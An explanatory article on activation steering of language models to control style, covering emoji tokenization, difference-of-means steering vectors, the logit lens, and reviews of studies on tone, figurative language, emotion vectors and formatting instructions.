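# Steering language models with activation vectors to control style, from tone and formatting to emoji

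## How a steering vector works and how a model writes an emoji

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its style, such as how formal it sounds or how many emoji it uses, comes from training, and people who want a different style usually ask for it in the prompt. Activation steering is another way to change the style. While the model runs, extra code adds a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, to the numbers the model is computing internally. This leaves the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) unchanged and requires no new instruction in the prompt. The introductory blog post *Implementing activation steering* gives a simple example. Subtracting the model's internal numbers for the word "Hate" from those for "Love" produces a steering vector. Adding that vector while the model processes "I hate the world" should move the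 internal meaning toward "I love the world".

It is less obvious that a model has a simple internal representation of a style, such as using emoji or writing in lowercase, than of a meaning, such as love or hate. If it does, strengthening that representation might make emoji more likely without guaranteeing them, which is mostly what happens in practice. Researchers have tested emoji directly only a few times, and much of the evidence on style concerns capitals, bullet points and single words. All of these experiments rely on the same few mechanisms.

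### Tokens and bytes

A model reads and writes tokens: words, parts of words, or for some characters only a few bytes. A tokenizer cuts the text into these units. Most tokenizers get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding, an algorithm that starts from very small pieces and keeps joining the pairs that occur together most often. The guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) puts typical vocabularies at 50 to 200 thousand tokens. Some are now larger. The tokenizer of Qwen3.8, a 2026 family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 248,077, according to Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*

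Emoji are awkward for this scheme because of how computers store them. A byte is a number from 0 to 255, which programmers write as two hexadecimal digits. UTF-8, which nearly all web pages use, stores each character as one to four bytes (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025, *UTF-8 Plumbing*). A plain English letter takes one byte. The character reference site Codepoints lists 🙂, officially "slightly smiling face", as the four bytes F0 9F 99 82. Changing the last byte to 83 produces 🙃. Hundreds of other emoji begin with F0 9F.

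If a tokenizer has a token for a whole emoji, the model can write it in one step. Otherwise the tokenizer splits the emoji into fragments. Qwen3.8's vocabulary includes 256 single-byte tokens, which can spell out any character. Zhang and colleagues measured how often the tokenizer uses them for characters outside plain English text. In WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, such fragments made up about 0.09% of tokens, but emoji accounted for 25% of the splits.

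When an emoji is split into several tokens, the model has to get them all right in a row. Firestone and colleagues proved that any vocabulary containing incomplete characters can produce sequences that are not valid text. Software usually shows the broken part as a replacement character. Making 🙂 more likely can therefore mean raising the probability of one token, or of a sequence whose first token may also begin a rocket or a skull. If a steering vector raised only the probability of that first token, the rest of the model would determine which emoji appears.

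### From activations to probabilities

Inside the model, each token position has its own running list of numbers, the residual stream. Every layer reads this list and adds something to it. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, writes the step as

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + blockₗ(hₗ₋₁)

where h is the residual stream at one position and ℓ is the layer. The values at one layer and one position are an activation. A direction is a fixed pattern across those numbers, and an activation can lie further or less far along it. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that turns up often in this research, the list has 2,304 numbers and passes through 26 layers.

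After the last layer, the model rescales the activation to a standard size and multiplies it by one more matrix, the unembedding. This matrix has a row for every token in the vocabulary. In Gemma-2-2B, that is 256,000 rows of 2,304 numbers each (Miyashita, 2026, *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*). Each token's score, called its logit, is the dot product of its row and the rescaled activation, found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. A token scores high when the activation points in the same direction as its row.

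The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the sum over all tokens:

p(token) = e^(its logit) / sum of e^(logit) over the vocabulary

The program that runs the model usually draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Under this formula, no token's probability is ever exactly 0 or 1, so steering can't guarantee that a token never appears. That requires blocking the token at the output.

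### Building and adding the vector

The commonest recipe for a steering vector is the difference of means. Collect activations on examples that have some property, collect others on examples that lack it, and subtract the second average from the first. Steering then replaces an activation h with

h' = h + c·v

where v is the vector and c is the strength.

Suppose a model's residual stream holds only two numbers. Three prompts containing "use emojis" give the activations (3,1), (5,1) and (4,4), and the same prompts without those words give (1,1), (1,3) and (1,2). The averages are (4,2) and (1,2), and subtracting the second from the first gives the steering vector v = (3,0). The second number varies between prompts for reasons unrelated to emoji, and averaging removes that variation. It usually wouldn't cancel exactly with only three examples, so real experiments use many more. Any other consistent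 difference between the two sets stays in the vector.

In this example, the vocabulary has two tokens, an emoji with the unembedding row (2,0) and a full stop with the row (0,1), and we skip the rescaling. A new prompt gives the activation (0,2). The emoji's logit is 0 and the full stop's is 2, so the emoji has a probability of 1/(1 + e²), or 12%. Steering at strength 0.5 changes the activation to (1.5, 2) and the logits to 3 and 2, which raises the emoji's probability to 73%.

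The same vector has a much weaker effect on an activation such as (0,6), where the full stop leads by 6 instead of 2:

| Strength c | Emoji probability at (0,2) | Emoji probability at (0,6) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.7% | 0.01% |
| 0 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 5% |
| 1 | 98% | 50% |

Each unit of strength adds 6 to the emoji's logit, wherever the vector is added. A strength of 0.5 therefore multiplies the odds of an emoji by about 20 in both columns. The results still differ widely because the starting odds were far apart.

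This causes trouble even within a single answer. Suppose (0,2) represents the end of a sentence, where an emoji would look natural, and (0,6) represents a position in the middle, with the full stop standing in for whatever word should come next. At strength 0.5, a sentence with twenty such middle positions would contain about one stray emoji on average, compared with 0.73 at the end. A lower strength removes most of the stray emoji, but also most of the wanted ones. A constant push is therefore badly suited to token gating, which means making a token appear when, and only when, it is wanted. Real models have some protection that the toy model lacks. When the vector is added at an early layer, the later layers process it together with the rest of the residual stream and may pass it on mainly where an emoji fits, though how well they do this is an empirical question.

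Steering a real model requires choosing a layer, the token positions and a strength. The layer determines how much computation remains between the vector and the output. A vector added at a late layer acts almost directly on the logits, as in the toy model, while one added at an early layer can change what later layers compute.

The experimenter has to decide where to collect activations and where to add the vector. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, does both at the final token of the prompt, just before the model begins its answer. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) instead averages activations over all the tokens of a response, but steers individual tokens. For emoji, these two ways of collecting activations would probably capture different things. The activation at the last prompt token can carry information about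 what the user asked for. An average over a 200-token answer with three emoji comes mostly from ordinary words, so it reflects the general character of the writing more than the moments when an emoji appears.

Researchers usually choose the strength by trial and error, though some methods calibrate it to each activation. Nadaf tried eight values between 0.5 and 5 and reported the best. Greater strength is not always better, and one reason is the rescaling before the unembedding. As Miyashita points out, rescaling discards the activation's length and keeps only its direction. If c·v is very large, the sum points almost exactly along v, and almost nothing remains of what the activation held about the topic or the grammar. The output may then be full of emoji and make no sense.

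### Reading a direction through the unembedding

The unembedding turns any list of numbers of the right length into token scores, so a researcher can apply it directly to the steering vector. In the toy model, v = (3,0) gives the emoji a score of 6 and the full stop a score of 0. With a real vocabulary, the highest-scoring tokens roughly describe what the vector promotes. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced this method in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT* to examine activations in the middle layers of GPT-2, and called it the logit lens.

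Sometimes the readings are literal. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports that a difference-of-means vector for surprise, taken from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, has "wow" as its top token. But in another model, the same method applied to programming with dates gave "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests". *SV-Detect* (2026), which is closer to style, uses vectors that separate machine-written from human-written text. The tokens that stood out included closing punctuation, formal word endings and decorative symbols. The paper cautions that readings from any single layer are noisy and relies only on patterns that recur across layers.

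Researchers disagree about whether a readable vector is also an effective one. Billa argues that readability predicts how well steering works. He built sets of prompts that each had two possible answers, applied the unembedding to the model's activations at every layer, and recorded how often the correct answer ranked highest. Across 24 such sets and five models, the best score at any layer predicted how far a difference-of-means vector could raise the probability of a chosen answer, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. The layer mattered a great deal. On five broader tasks in Gemma-2-2B, the correct answer never ranked highest before layer 16 and emerged clearly only between layers 18 and 24. When Billa tried to turn the answer "London" into "Paris", steering worked at the layer he recommended but had no effect at the middle layer, a common default.

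Nadaf found close to the opposite, though he had expected a similar result. He made his vectors by taking activations from prompts that demonstrated a task, such as giving the past tense of a verb, and subtracting activations from prompts with no demonstrations. Across 12 tasks and six models, vectors that steered with more than 90% accuracy still read as incoherent lists of tokens. They worked best around layers 2 to 8, whereas the answers became readable only around layers 28 to 32. On capitalizing a word, the task closest to style, steering reached 41% to 87% accuracy on the Llama and Gemma models but only 3% to 9% on Mistral. Nadaf had predicted almost complete failure on this task.

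The two results may differ because the vectors were built to do different jobs. Billa contrasted prompts that lead to one particular token with prompts that lead to others, so his vectors represent an answer. Nadaf's vectors come from contrasting prompts that set a task with prompts that do not, so they represent something more like an instruction that later layers still have to carry out. If that is right, a vector for 🙂 should be readable and should work in late layers, while a vector for "use emojis" might work in early layers and read as nonsense. Neither author tested emoji, so this is a guess.

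Better lenses help only in part. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) of methods for studying the inside of models, describes the logit lens alongside two successors. The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer. Nadaf tried a simple version, which closed only one of 14 gaps between what he could steer and what he could read. The Jacobian lens, introduced by Anthropic's researchers in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, estimates how a small change at a given layer alters the model's final activations at the current and later positions in the text. The estimate is averaged over a thousand prompts. This lens recovers sensible words from layers where the plain logit lens gives noise, though roughly the first third of the model stays hard to read.

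All of these lenses score individual tokens. An emoji that the tokenizer splits into pieces has no row of its own in the unembedding, so a lens could list meaningless byte fragments for a vector that promotes that emoji.

### A style, a request and a token

Steering toward emoji can target a style, a request or a token, and the examples determine which of these a difference of means captures. In a style such as cheerful writing, emoji are one feature among several, and subtracting the mean activation for flat texts from the mean for cheerful ones gives a style vector. The request "use emojis" applies to the whole answer and leaves open which emoji to use and where. Comparing the same questions with and without it gives a request vector. A token, such as 🙂, appears at a particular point in the text, and subtracting the mean for places where it does not come next from the mean for places where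 it does gives a token vector.

A vector meant to control one feature of style can easily end up controlling another. Texts full of emoji are usually also warm and informal, so a vector built from them might make the model more effusive, with more emoji as a side effect. Counting emoji alone would not reveal this. A better check is to steer an answer on a dry or sad subject and see whether emoji appear without the warmth.

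ChatGPT already has separate settings for emoji, warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI's help page, *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, lists the emoji levels as More, Default and Less, and illustrates each setting with advice on preparing for a job interview. The more enthusiastic answer contains no emoji. The answer with more emoji is fairly brisk and uses five different ones: 🔎, ⭐, 🎤, 💬 and ✅. A vector for the token 🙂 would not have produced any of them. On Less, ChatGPT should use emoji sparingly in chatty replies and leave them out of informational ones, which is a kind of gating. OpenAI does not explain how the settings act on the model. They could work by adding text to the prompt, and there is no reason to assume they use steering.

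People want to move this setting both ways. When OpenAI announced it in December 2025, Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reported that some users were complaining about the tone of the company's latest model. In May 2026 OpenAI advertised "fewer gratuitous emoji" as an improvement in its new default model, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). A steering method therefore has to work with both positive and negative strengths, and one may be harder than the other. If a model almost never writes emoji on some kind of prompt, subtracting the vector there can have little effect on how many it writes.

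Emoji are also easy to measure. To score cheerfulness, researchers need human readers or a second language model to judge the text, and both have biases. A few lines of code can count emoji once researchers decide whether symbols like ✓ and ™ qualify. The count is exact, but it doesn't measure whether an emoji suits the text, so a 🎉 counts the same in a birthday message as in a letter of condolence.

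## Style vectors taken from labelled text

Early work on steering style was mostly about tone. Researchers took texts that people had already labelled, for example as positive, angry or Shakespearean, and used the difference between the groups' mean activations as a steering vector. They built on an even simpler method that used a single pair of prompts.

### One pair of prompts

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, introduced activation addition. They worked mostly with GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. The procedure has four steps:

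1. Pick two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pad the shorter one with spaces until both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the activations just before a chosen layer.
3. Subtract the second set of activations from the first, position by position.
4. Multiply the difference by the strength and add it, at the same layer, to the first few positions of the user's prompt. The model then carries on as usual.

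The vector directly changes only the start of the prompt and involves no averaging. It affects later positions through attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier tokens.

The demonstrations are striking, though the researchers showed the best of three attempts. GPT-2-XL normally continued "I hate you because" with an insult. With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector, it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." Vectors could also change the topic, and one for weddings raised the share of completions with wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90% at the best layer.

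Sentiment was harder to change. In experiments added later, the group tried to make Meta's Llama-3-8B continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment. Steering raised the success rate from 42% to 67% on negative reviews and from 14% to 27% on positive ones. The text became less fluent in both cases.

Turner and colleagues tested whether the vector merely acts like an extra word in the prompt. Their "Anger" minus "Calm" vector made completions angrier when they added it at layer 20. They then took the difference between the numbers that represent the two words before any layer has processed them, and added that at layer 20 instead. This had almost no effect, so the steering depended on something the first 20 layers had computed from the words.

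The failures are at least as useful for thinking about emoji. Adding "Love" without subtracting anything left the completions hateful, probably because much of any word's activation is unrelated to its meaning, and subtracting "Hate" cancels that part. The team also spent about an hour looking for a vector that would make GPT-2-XL write French, but attempts such as "Je m'appelle" minus "My name is" failed. A reader of their write-up later reported success with a set of sentences that start in English and end in French. If that is right, the model did have a usable direction for French and the single pair was a poor example of it, so a failed vector is weak evidence that a direction doesn't exist.

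Another failure resembles token gating. Turner and colleagues used one prompt that described a rule, that a special shout follows every use of the word "goose", and another that just mentioned being able to say "goose". They added the difference between the two prompts' activations to a passage about geese in New York's parks. The output was garbled, with fragments of shouting scattered through it. The vector seems to have carried over some of the shouting but not the condition for when to shout. This is only one example from an old model, but a rule such as "put an emoji at the end of each paragraph" has the same form.

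### Averages over thousands of texts

In *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024) at the German Aerospace Center derived steering vectors from datasets instead of a pair of prompts. They used Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot based on Meta's first LLaMA model. To compute a style vector, they took the model's mean activation over texts in one style and subtracted its mean over texts in all the other styles, so the style didn't need an opposite. Disgust, for example, has no obvious opposite, but comments that express other emotions are easy to average.

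The study compared this method with one that needs much more computation. The second method starts with a vector of random numbers and adjusts it for up to 400 rounds, so that adding it to the model's activations makes the model write one particular sentence from an empty prompt. The researchers did this for many sentences, averaged the resulting vectors by style, and subtracted as before. To limit the computation, they used only sentences of up to 50 characters, but many attempts still failed to reproduce their sentence well enough to use.

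| Dataset | Styles | Usable trained vectors per layer | Time to train them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp restaurant reviews | positive, negative | 470 | 150 hours |
| GoEmotions (Reddit comments) | six basic emotions | 89 | about 100 hours |
| Shakespeare and modern paraphrases | Shakespearean, modern | 491 | 150 hours |

Recording activations took at most 8 hours per dataset and covered every text. The resulting vectors also steered more strongly than those that take longer to produce, so almost nobody working on style now needs the slower method.

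To choose layers, Konen and colleagues checked how well a simple classifier could tell positive from negative reviews using the activations alone. From the third layer onward, it ranked a random positive review above a random negative one at least 97% of the time. It was nearly perfect at layers 18 to 20, where steering had also been most effective in a small pilot. In the main experiments, they steered only at those three layers, so the results show that steering works there but give little evidence about whether it would fail at other layers.

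The researchers then steered the answers to 99 prompts. The vectors clearly shifted sentiment and emotion, as scored by automatic classifiers, on the 49 prompts that left room for opinion, such as "Describe a piece of artwork". They changed almost nothing on the 50 factual prompts, such as "Who painted the Mona Lisa?" A short factual answer has few places where a different word would be plausible, which would presumably limit emoji too.

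Adding "Write the answer in a positive manner" to the prompt barely changed the sentiment scores. That probably reflects how poorly Alpaca followed instructions more than any general advantage of steering. The only results for the Shakespeare vectors are sample answers. One uses recognisably old-fashioned language, defining happiness as a state "wherein the soul is freed from the bondage of sorrow".

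Steering too strongly made the text incoherent. With a trained vector for sadness at strength 1, the model produced a character who was "an elderly woman with a sadly sadly sadly", and the word kept repeating. Konen and colleagues found that the safe limit on strength varied with the prompt and the style.

The vectors also captured features of the text beyond the labelled style. When the researchers asked about a typical family's day in 1980 and steered toward positive sentiment with the Yelp vector, the answer was largely about delicious meals. Both halves of the dataset are restaurant reviews, so food as a topic should mostly cancel in the subtraction. The vector probably still contains the way reviewers express approval, which is by praising the food. Emoji could enter a joy vector in the same way, if joyful Reddit comments contain more of them than fearful or angry ones.

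### What readers noticed

The 2024 study relied on classifiers, so it didn't show whether people would notice the difference. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues from the same group tested this with 190 readers. They used a variant of Llama-3-8B, derived vectors for six emotions from GoEmotions, and generated answers to 19 prompts at strengths from 0 to 0.35. Ten people per prompt rated each answer for all six emotions and for comprehensibility, on scales from 0 to 7.

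| Target emotion | Rating without steering | Rating at strength 0.35 | Correlation between readers and classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 | 0.985 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 | 0.973 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 | 0.971 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 | 0.813 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 | 0.758 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 | 0.157 |

The average correlation is 0.776, but each correlation compares just eight pairs of averages, one per strength. A high value therefore means only that both curves rose together as the strength increased. Individual readers agreed with one another only modestly, but averaging over ten people made the ratings reliable.

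Readers also noticed side effects that the classifier mostly missed. When Diallo and colleagues steered toward anger, readers saw more disgust and sadness as well. The classifier did detect some of this, and scored disgust well above anger. Steering toward one tone evidently strengthens related tones too.

Text quality stayed steady until a strength of about 0.15 to 0.2 and then declined for most emotions, though only slightly for joy and sadness. These strengths can't be compared with Konen's much larger ones, because the researchers here added a vector at every layer instead of at three.

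Surprise was the only emotion for which steering failed. Scarce data can't explain this, since GoEmotions supplied 5,839 surprised comments and only 814 fearful ones, yet steering toward fear worked very well. The failure also doesn't show that models lack a direction for surprise, because, as mentioned earlier, a surprise vector in a Gemma model had "wow" as its top token. Perhaps surprise needs something unexpected to react to, which ordinary answers don't contain. Styles that suit only certain moments in a text, such as emoji, may be harder to impose on all of it, but this is speculation.

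### Figures of speech across languages

A vector might work for uninteresting reasons, such as promoting words that were common in its examples. One test is to compute the vector from text in one language and apply it when the model writes in another. Chinese examples contain no English words for the vector to promote, so any effect on English text must come from something the two languages share inside the model.

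In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) built vectors for idiom, metaphor, irony and sarcasm, using four models and six languages. Each vector was the difference between a model's mean activations on up to 500 figurative sentences and on an equal number of plain image captions in the same language. They then asked a model to continue a new caption, without mentioning style, and used another language model to judge whether the figure of speech appeared. In a manual check of 800 outputs, the judge's labels matched a person's 93.5% of the time.

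Across 408 combinations of model, figure of speech and language pair, steering with a vector from another language raised the average rate from 12.1% to 20.4%. Of these combinations, 233 showed a statistically significant increase and 6 a significant decrease. The average hides large differences:

| Figure of speech | Unsteered | Steered from another language |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphor | 32.2% | 49.4% |
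| Idiom | 5.8% | 11.4% |
| Irony | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Sarcasm | 1.3% | 2.3% |

To find out what the languages share, the researchers split each vector into two parts. Let v be a language's own vector and m the average of the other languages' vectors for the same figure of speech, both scaled to length 1. The part of v that does not lie along m is

r = v − (v·m)m

They scaled r back to length 1 and steered with each vector at the same strength. Steering with m did as well as or better than v in 15 of 24 averages, one for each combination of model and language. Steering with r did worse than v in all 24. Most of the vectors' effect therefore came from a direction common to several languages. The remainder, r, still had some effect, and for Italian metaphors in one model it was nearly as effective as v.

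The shared direction is rather broad. In a control on English and Chinese, Liu and colleagues steered with vectors for the wrong figures of speech, such as idiom, irony and sarcasm when the target was metaphor. The matching vectors raised the rate from 16.1% to 25.3%, and the mismatched ones raised it to 22.8%. Almost three quarters of the gain therefore did not depend on which figure of speech the examples contained. Some of it could come from the difference between lively writing and the flat style of image captions.

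A small follow-up suggests this isn't the whole explanation. The researchers had a language model write 50 pairs of sentences in English and 50 in Chinese, with each pair expressing the same meaning as a metaphor and literally. Vectors from these pairs worked about as well as the originals. With English examples and English output, the share of metaphors rose from 30% to 76%.

Steering reduced coherence. In Qwen3-8B, one of the four models, the cross-language vectors raised the share of mostly incoherent outputs from 1.5% to 20.9%. In a test on English, metaphors peaked at 65%, then fell to 46% when the researchers doubled the steering strength, by which point most of the text was incoherent. Sarcasm never exceeded 1% at any strength they tried at that layer.

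Asking directly for the figure of speech worked far better than cross-language steering. It produced the requested figure in 51% of Qwen3-8B's outputs and 87% of Ministral-3-8B's, compared with 20% and 26% for steering. The model's ability in the target language also affects the results. Bengali examples gave Qwen3-8B some of the most effective vectors for other languages, but no other language's vectors helped it write figurative Bengali, which it did only 21% of the time even when asked directly.

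### Emotion vectors in Claude

The largest study of tone directions uses a much more capable model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, each story featuring a character who feels that emotion. They averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and subtracted the average across all emotions. They then removed the main patterns of variation that also appear in emotionally neutral text, which partly corrects the kind of contamination that put food into the Yelp vector.

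Several tests suggest that the vectors respond to meaning as well as wording. In one, a user cheerfully reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. Two versions of the message differ only in the dose, which is either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams. In the later layers, activations lay further along the "terrified" direction for the dangerous 8,000-milligram dose.

The vectors also affect behaviour. The researchers asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while Claude read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. A separate check confirmed that steering makes the text match the emotion.

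Researchers dispute how much this proves about emotion *concepts*. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeats part of the procedure with static word vectors, an older method that gives each word the same list of numbers in every context. Averages of these vectors could also identify the emotion in a story, even on new topics and when the story never named the emotion, because a story about a desperate man, for example, is full of words that tend to occur near "desperate". *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) raises the possibility that the emotion vectors instead represent kinds of situations that people happen to describe in emotional terms. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* tries to control for wording by using inputs without any emotion words and guiding the model to express different emotions about them, but the guidance must still differ from one emotion to the next.

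These objections mostly concern what the directions mean. Static word vectors can't explain why adding a direction changes what Claude writes or chooses, and this effect matters more for controlling style. Someone who wants cheerful text may not care whether the vector represents cheerfulness or situations in which people are cheerful, unless it makes the model invent events such as birthday parties.

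Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the emotion directions track the emotion relevant to the current phrase and the text about to follow, not a lasting mood. The activation just before Claude's answer predicted the answer's emotional tone with a correlation of 0.87. The researchers also looked for a direction that would stay active throughout a character's speech, but found no convincing one. If emoji work similarly, the model's own signal would rise where an emoji fits and fall elsewhere, while a constant steering vector has the same strength everywhere.

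### Hearts and exclamation marks

The same study comes closest to providing evidence on emoji in this line of work. When the researchers applied the unembedding to the "loving" vector, the five highest-scoring tokens included ♥, which software may display as a plain symbol or as an emoji. For the "sad" vector, the five lowest-scoring tokens included an exclamation mark. Short stories contain few heart symbols, so the model probably learned the link between affection and ♥ in training rather than from the examples.

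Whether that push is enough to make hearts appear depends on how likely they were to begin with, as in the toy model, and the study doesn't report how many hearts appeared in steered text. The other experiments measured tone with classifiers, human ratings or a language model as judge. Anyone who still has the steered outputs could count the emoji in a few minutes. Even if a joy vector doubled the number, that wouldn't show whether the model has a direction for emoji separate from joy.

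Researchers could separate the two by borrowing Liu's matched pairs and comparing the same texts with and without their emoji. Such pairs are easy to make, but they have a drawback that applies only partly to metaphors. In a left-to-right model, the activations at any position depend only on the text up to that point. Before the first emoji, the two versions are identical and their activations cancel. The vector would therefore come almost entirely from positions at or after an emoji, and would mainly represent that one has already appeared. Adding it might make another emoji more likely, since texts with one often have several, but it would contain little information about whether the model is about to write the first.

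## Vectors taken from a request such as "answer in lowercase"

A vector taken from a request avoids the problem with matched texts. Adding "use emojis" to a question changes the model's activations before the model has written anything, so the request must cause the change.

In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) built vectors this way for requests about format, length and single words. The format requests included lowercase, capitals, bullet lists and highlighted text. They didn't test emoji, but a program can count emoji about as easily as it can check these formats.

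### A request measured at the end of the prompt

The prompts come from IFEval, a public collection of 541 prompts whose instructions a script can check. The researchers had GPT-4o remove the instructions, leaving plain questions, and then add each format instruction to every question. This gave about 450 examples per instruction.

They ran a model on both versions of each question and recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt. Chat software wraps each message in markers that show who is speaking, so in a chatbot this token usually comes from the marker that opens the assistant's turn, not from the user's text.

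Let xᵢ be the activation for question i at some layer, and xᵢ⁺ the activation for the same question with the instruction. For N questions, the vector is

v = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ)

u = v / ‖v‖

Dividing by ‖v‖, the length of v, gives u a length of 1, so u holds only the direction. The strength then comes from a calculation instead of trial and error:

z = (1/N) Σ xᵢ⁺·u

c = z − x·u

The dot product x·u measures how far the current activation x lies along u, and z is how far activations usually lie along u when the instruction is present. The steered activation is x + c·u, where c = z − x·u, so it always lies exactly z along u.

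In the toy model with an emoji and a full stop, the three "use emojis" prompts had the activations (3,1), (5,1) and (4,4), and the difference of means was (3,0). So u is (1,0), and z is the average of 3, 5 and 4, which is 4.

| Activation | Already along u | Strength c | Emoji probability before | Emoji probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,2) | 0 | 4 | 12% | 99.8% |
| (0,6) | 0 | 4 | 0.2% | 88% |
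| (6,6) | 6 | −2 | 99.8% | 88% |

Calibration prevents overshooting and pulls back an activation that already lies too far along u, but it also removes differences that may be useful for choosing the next token. In the last two rows, one activation initially favors an emoji and the other disfavors it, yet both end at (4,6). This is harmless for lowercase, which should apply to every word of the answer, but it would work poorly for emoji. The value z also comes from a single position, the end of the prompt, and Stolfo and colleagues apply it at every position.

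To choose a layer, they tried several on 96 separate prompts. They rejected any layer at which some outputs became too predictable to GPT-2, since very predictable text often repeats the same phrase. If no remaining layer improved compliance with an instruction, they left the model unsteered for that instruction.

### What the vectors contain

Before steering, the researchers looked for signs that Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, represents the request itself. They compared activations by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Different questions that asked for quotation marks around the answer had more similar activations than different questions with no instruction. The effect was stronger for "answer in Urdu", where two unrelated questions with the request had more similar activations than the same question with and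 without it.

Shared wording may explain part of this. Prompts that make the same request also have some words in common, often near the end, which alone makes their activations more similar. IFEval phrases its instructions in several ways, which weakens this explanation without ruling it out.

The second piece of evidence comes from applying the unembedding to the vectors. These are some of the highest-scoring tokens for Phi-3:

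| Request | Layer | Tokens the vector promotes |
|---|---|---|
| JSON format | 18 | [{, json, JSON |
| Bullet list | 28 | •, * |
| Capitals | 28 | PRO, TH, FOR, AND |
| Lowercase | 18 | lower, lowest, russ |
| German | 16 | die, im, dies |
| Urdu | 24 | Islam, Pakistan, Pak |

JSON uses many brackets and braces, so an answer in JSON could plausibly begin with "[{". The sample instruction for bullet lists uses asterisks as bullets, so the bullet vector's "•" may come from what the model has learned about lists rather than from the wording of the prompts. If the "use emojis" vector works the same way, it could promote particular emoji that no prompt contained.

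These readings differ in kind. The German and capitals vectors promote pieces of the answer. The lowercase vector promotes the word "lower", which most lowercase answers wouldn't contain and which looks more like a name for the request. The Urdu vector promotes English words for a country and a religion, and someone who saw only that list might guess that the vector makes the model write *about* Pakistan.

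The researchers also mapped the differences from individual questions with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together. Lowercase, JSON, quotation marks, titles and "no commas" each formed a separate cluster. The two requests about capitals, one for the whole answer and one for a few words, lay near each other. The differences were scattered for two other requests, one to answer with a fixed phrase such as "My answer is yes" and one to end with a particular sentence. Steering later failed on both.

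### Results in four models

Without a written instruction or steering, the models complied about 10% of the time, by accident. An answer may happen to contain no commas, for example. Steering raised this to about 30%. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, list the figures for each model and add a rerun with the original code:

| Model | No request | Steering only | Steering only, rerun | Written request | Written request and steering |
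|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.9% | 30.1% | 29.0% | 72.5% | 78.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.6% | 30.1% | 39.1% | 66.8% | 76.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8% | 14.1% | 19.8% | 61.8% | 63.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.4% | 28.9% | 30.8% | 85.7% | 86.6% |

"About 30%" therefore overstates Mistral's result. When the prompt did contain the instruction, steering noticeably helped Phi-3 and the smaller Gemma, though only Phi-3's gain was statistically significant in the original study's test.

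The averages combine some very good results with many zeros. There were twelve format instructions, not counting requests for a particular language. In each model, steering alone didn't help with four or five of them at any layer. Some of the instructions are also unfair tests of steering. An IFEval prompt may require exactly six bullet points, but a vector averaged over requests for different numbers can't specify that number.

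Steering worked best on letter case. In Phi-3 and Gemma 2 2B, steering alone produced all-lowercase and all-capitals answers more often than the written instruction did. Phi-3 also improved a lot on highlighting, which requires putting asterisks around parts of the answer. Of these tasks, highlighting is probably the closest to using emoji, because the model has to choose where the symbols go. But the script only counts the highlights, so the result doesn't show that Phi-3 put them in sensible places.

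Steering worked less well for other symbols. For the instruction to include a title inside double angle brackets, the examples formed a neat cluster on the map, but steering alone helped only Gemma 2 9B. In some of the failures, the model wrote one angle bracket after another, evidently because the vector pushed it strongly toward the right symbol but gave it no useful information about when to stop. An emoji vector could easily fail in the same way.

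JSON fails differently: the vector for Phi-3 promotes exactly the right tokens, but it didn't make Phi-3 write JSON more often at any layer without a written request. Valid JSON needs every bracket and comma in place until the end, so making the right first token more likely isn't enough.

Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the same general pattern in different models with a newer benchmark, *RealControlBench*. They built vectors from 1,014 questions with and without each of five requests, then tested them on 1,014 other questions that contained no request. An answer counted as a success only if it passed a script's check and a language model judged that it was coherent and addressed the question.

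| Model | No steering | Difference of means | Best steering method | Written request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.2% | 38.0% | 39.3% | 95.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5% | 26.4% | 28.0% | 90.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.5% | 33.4% | 34.0% | 89.9% |

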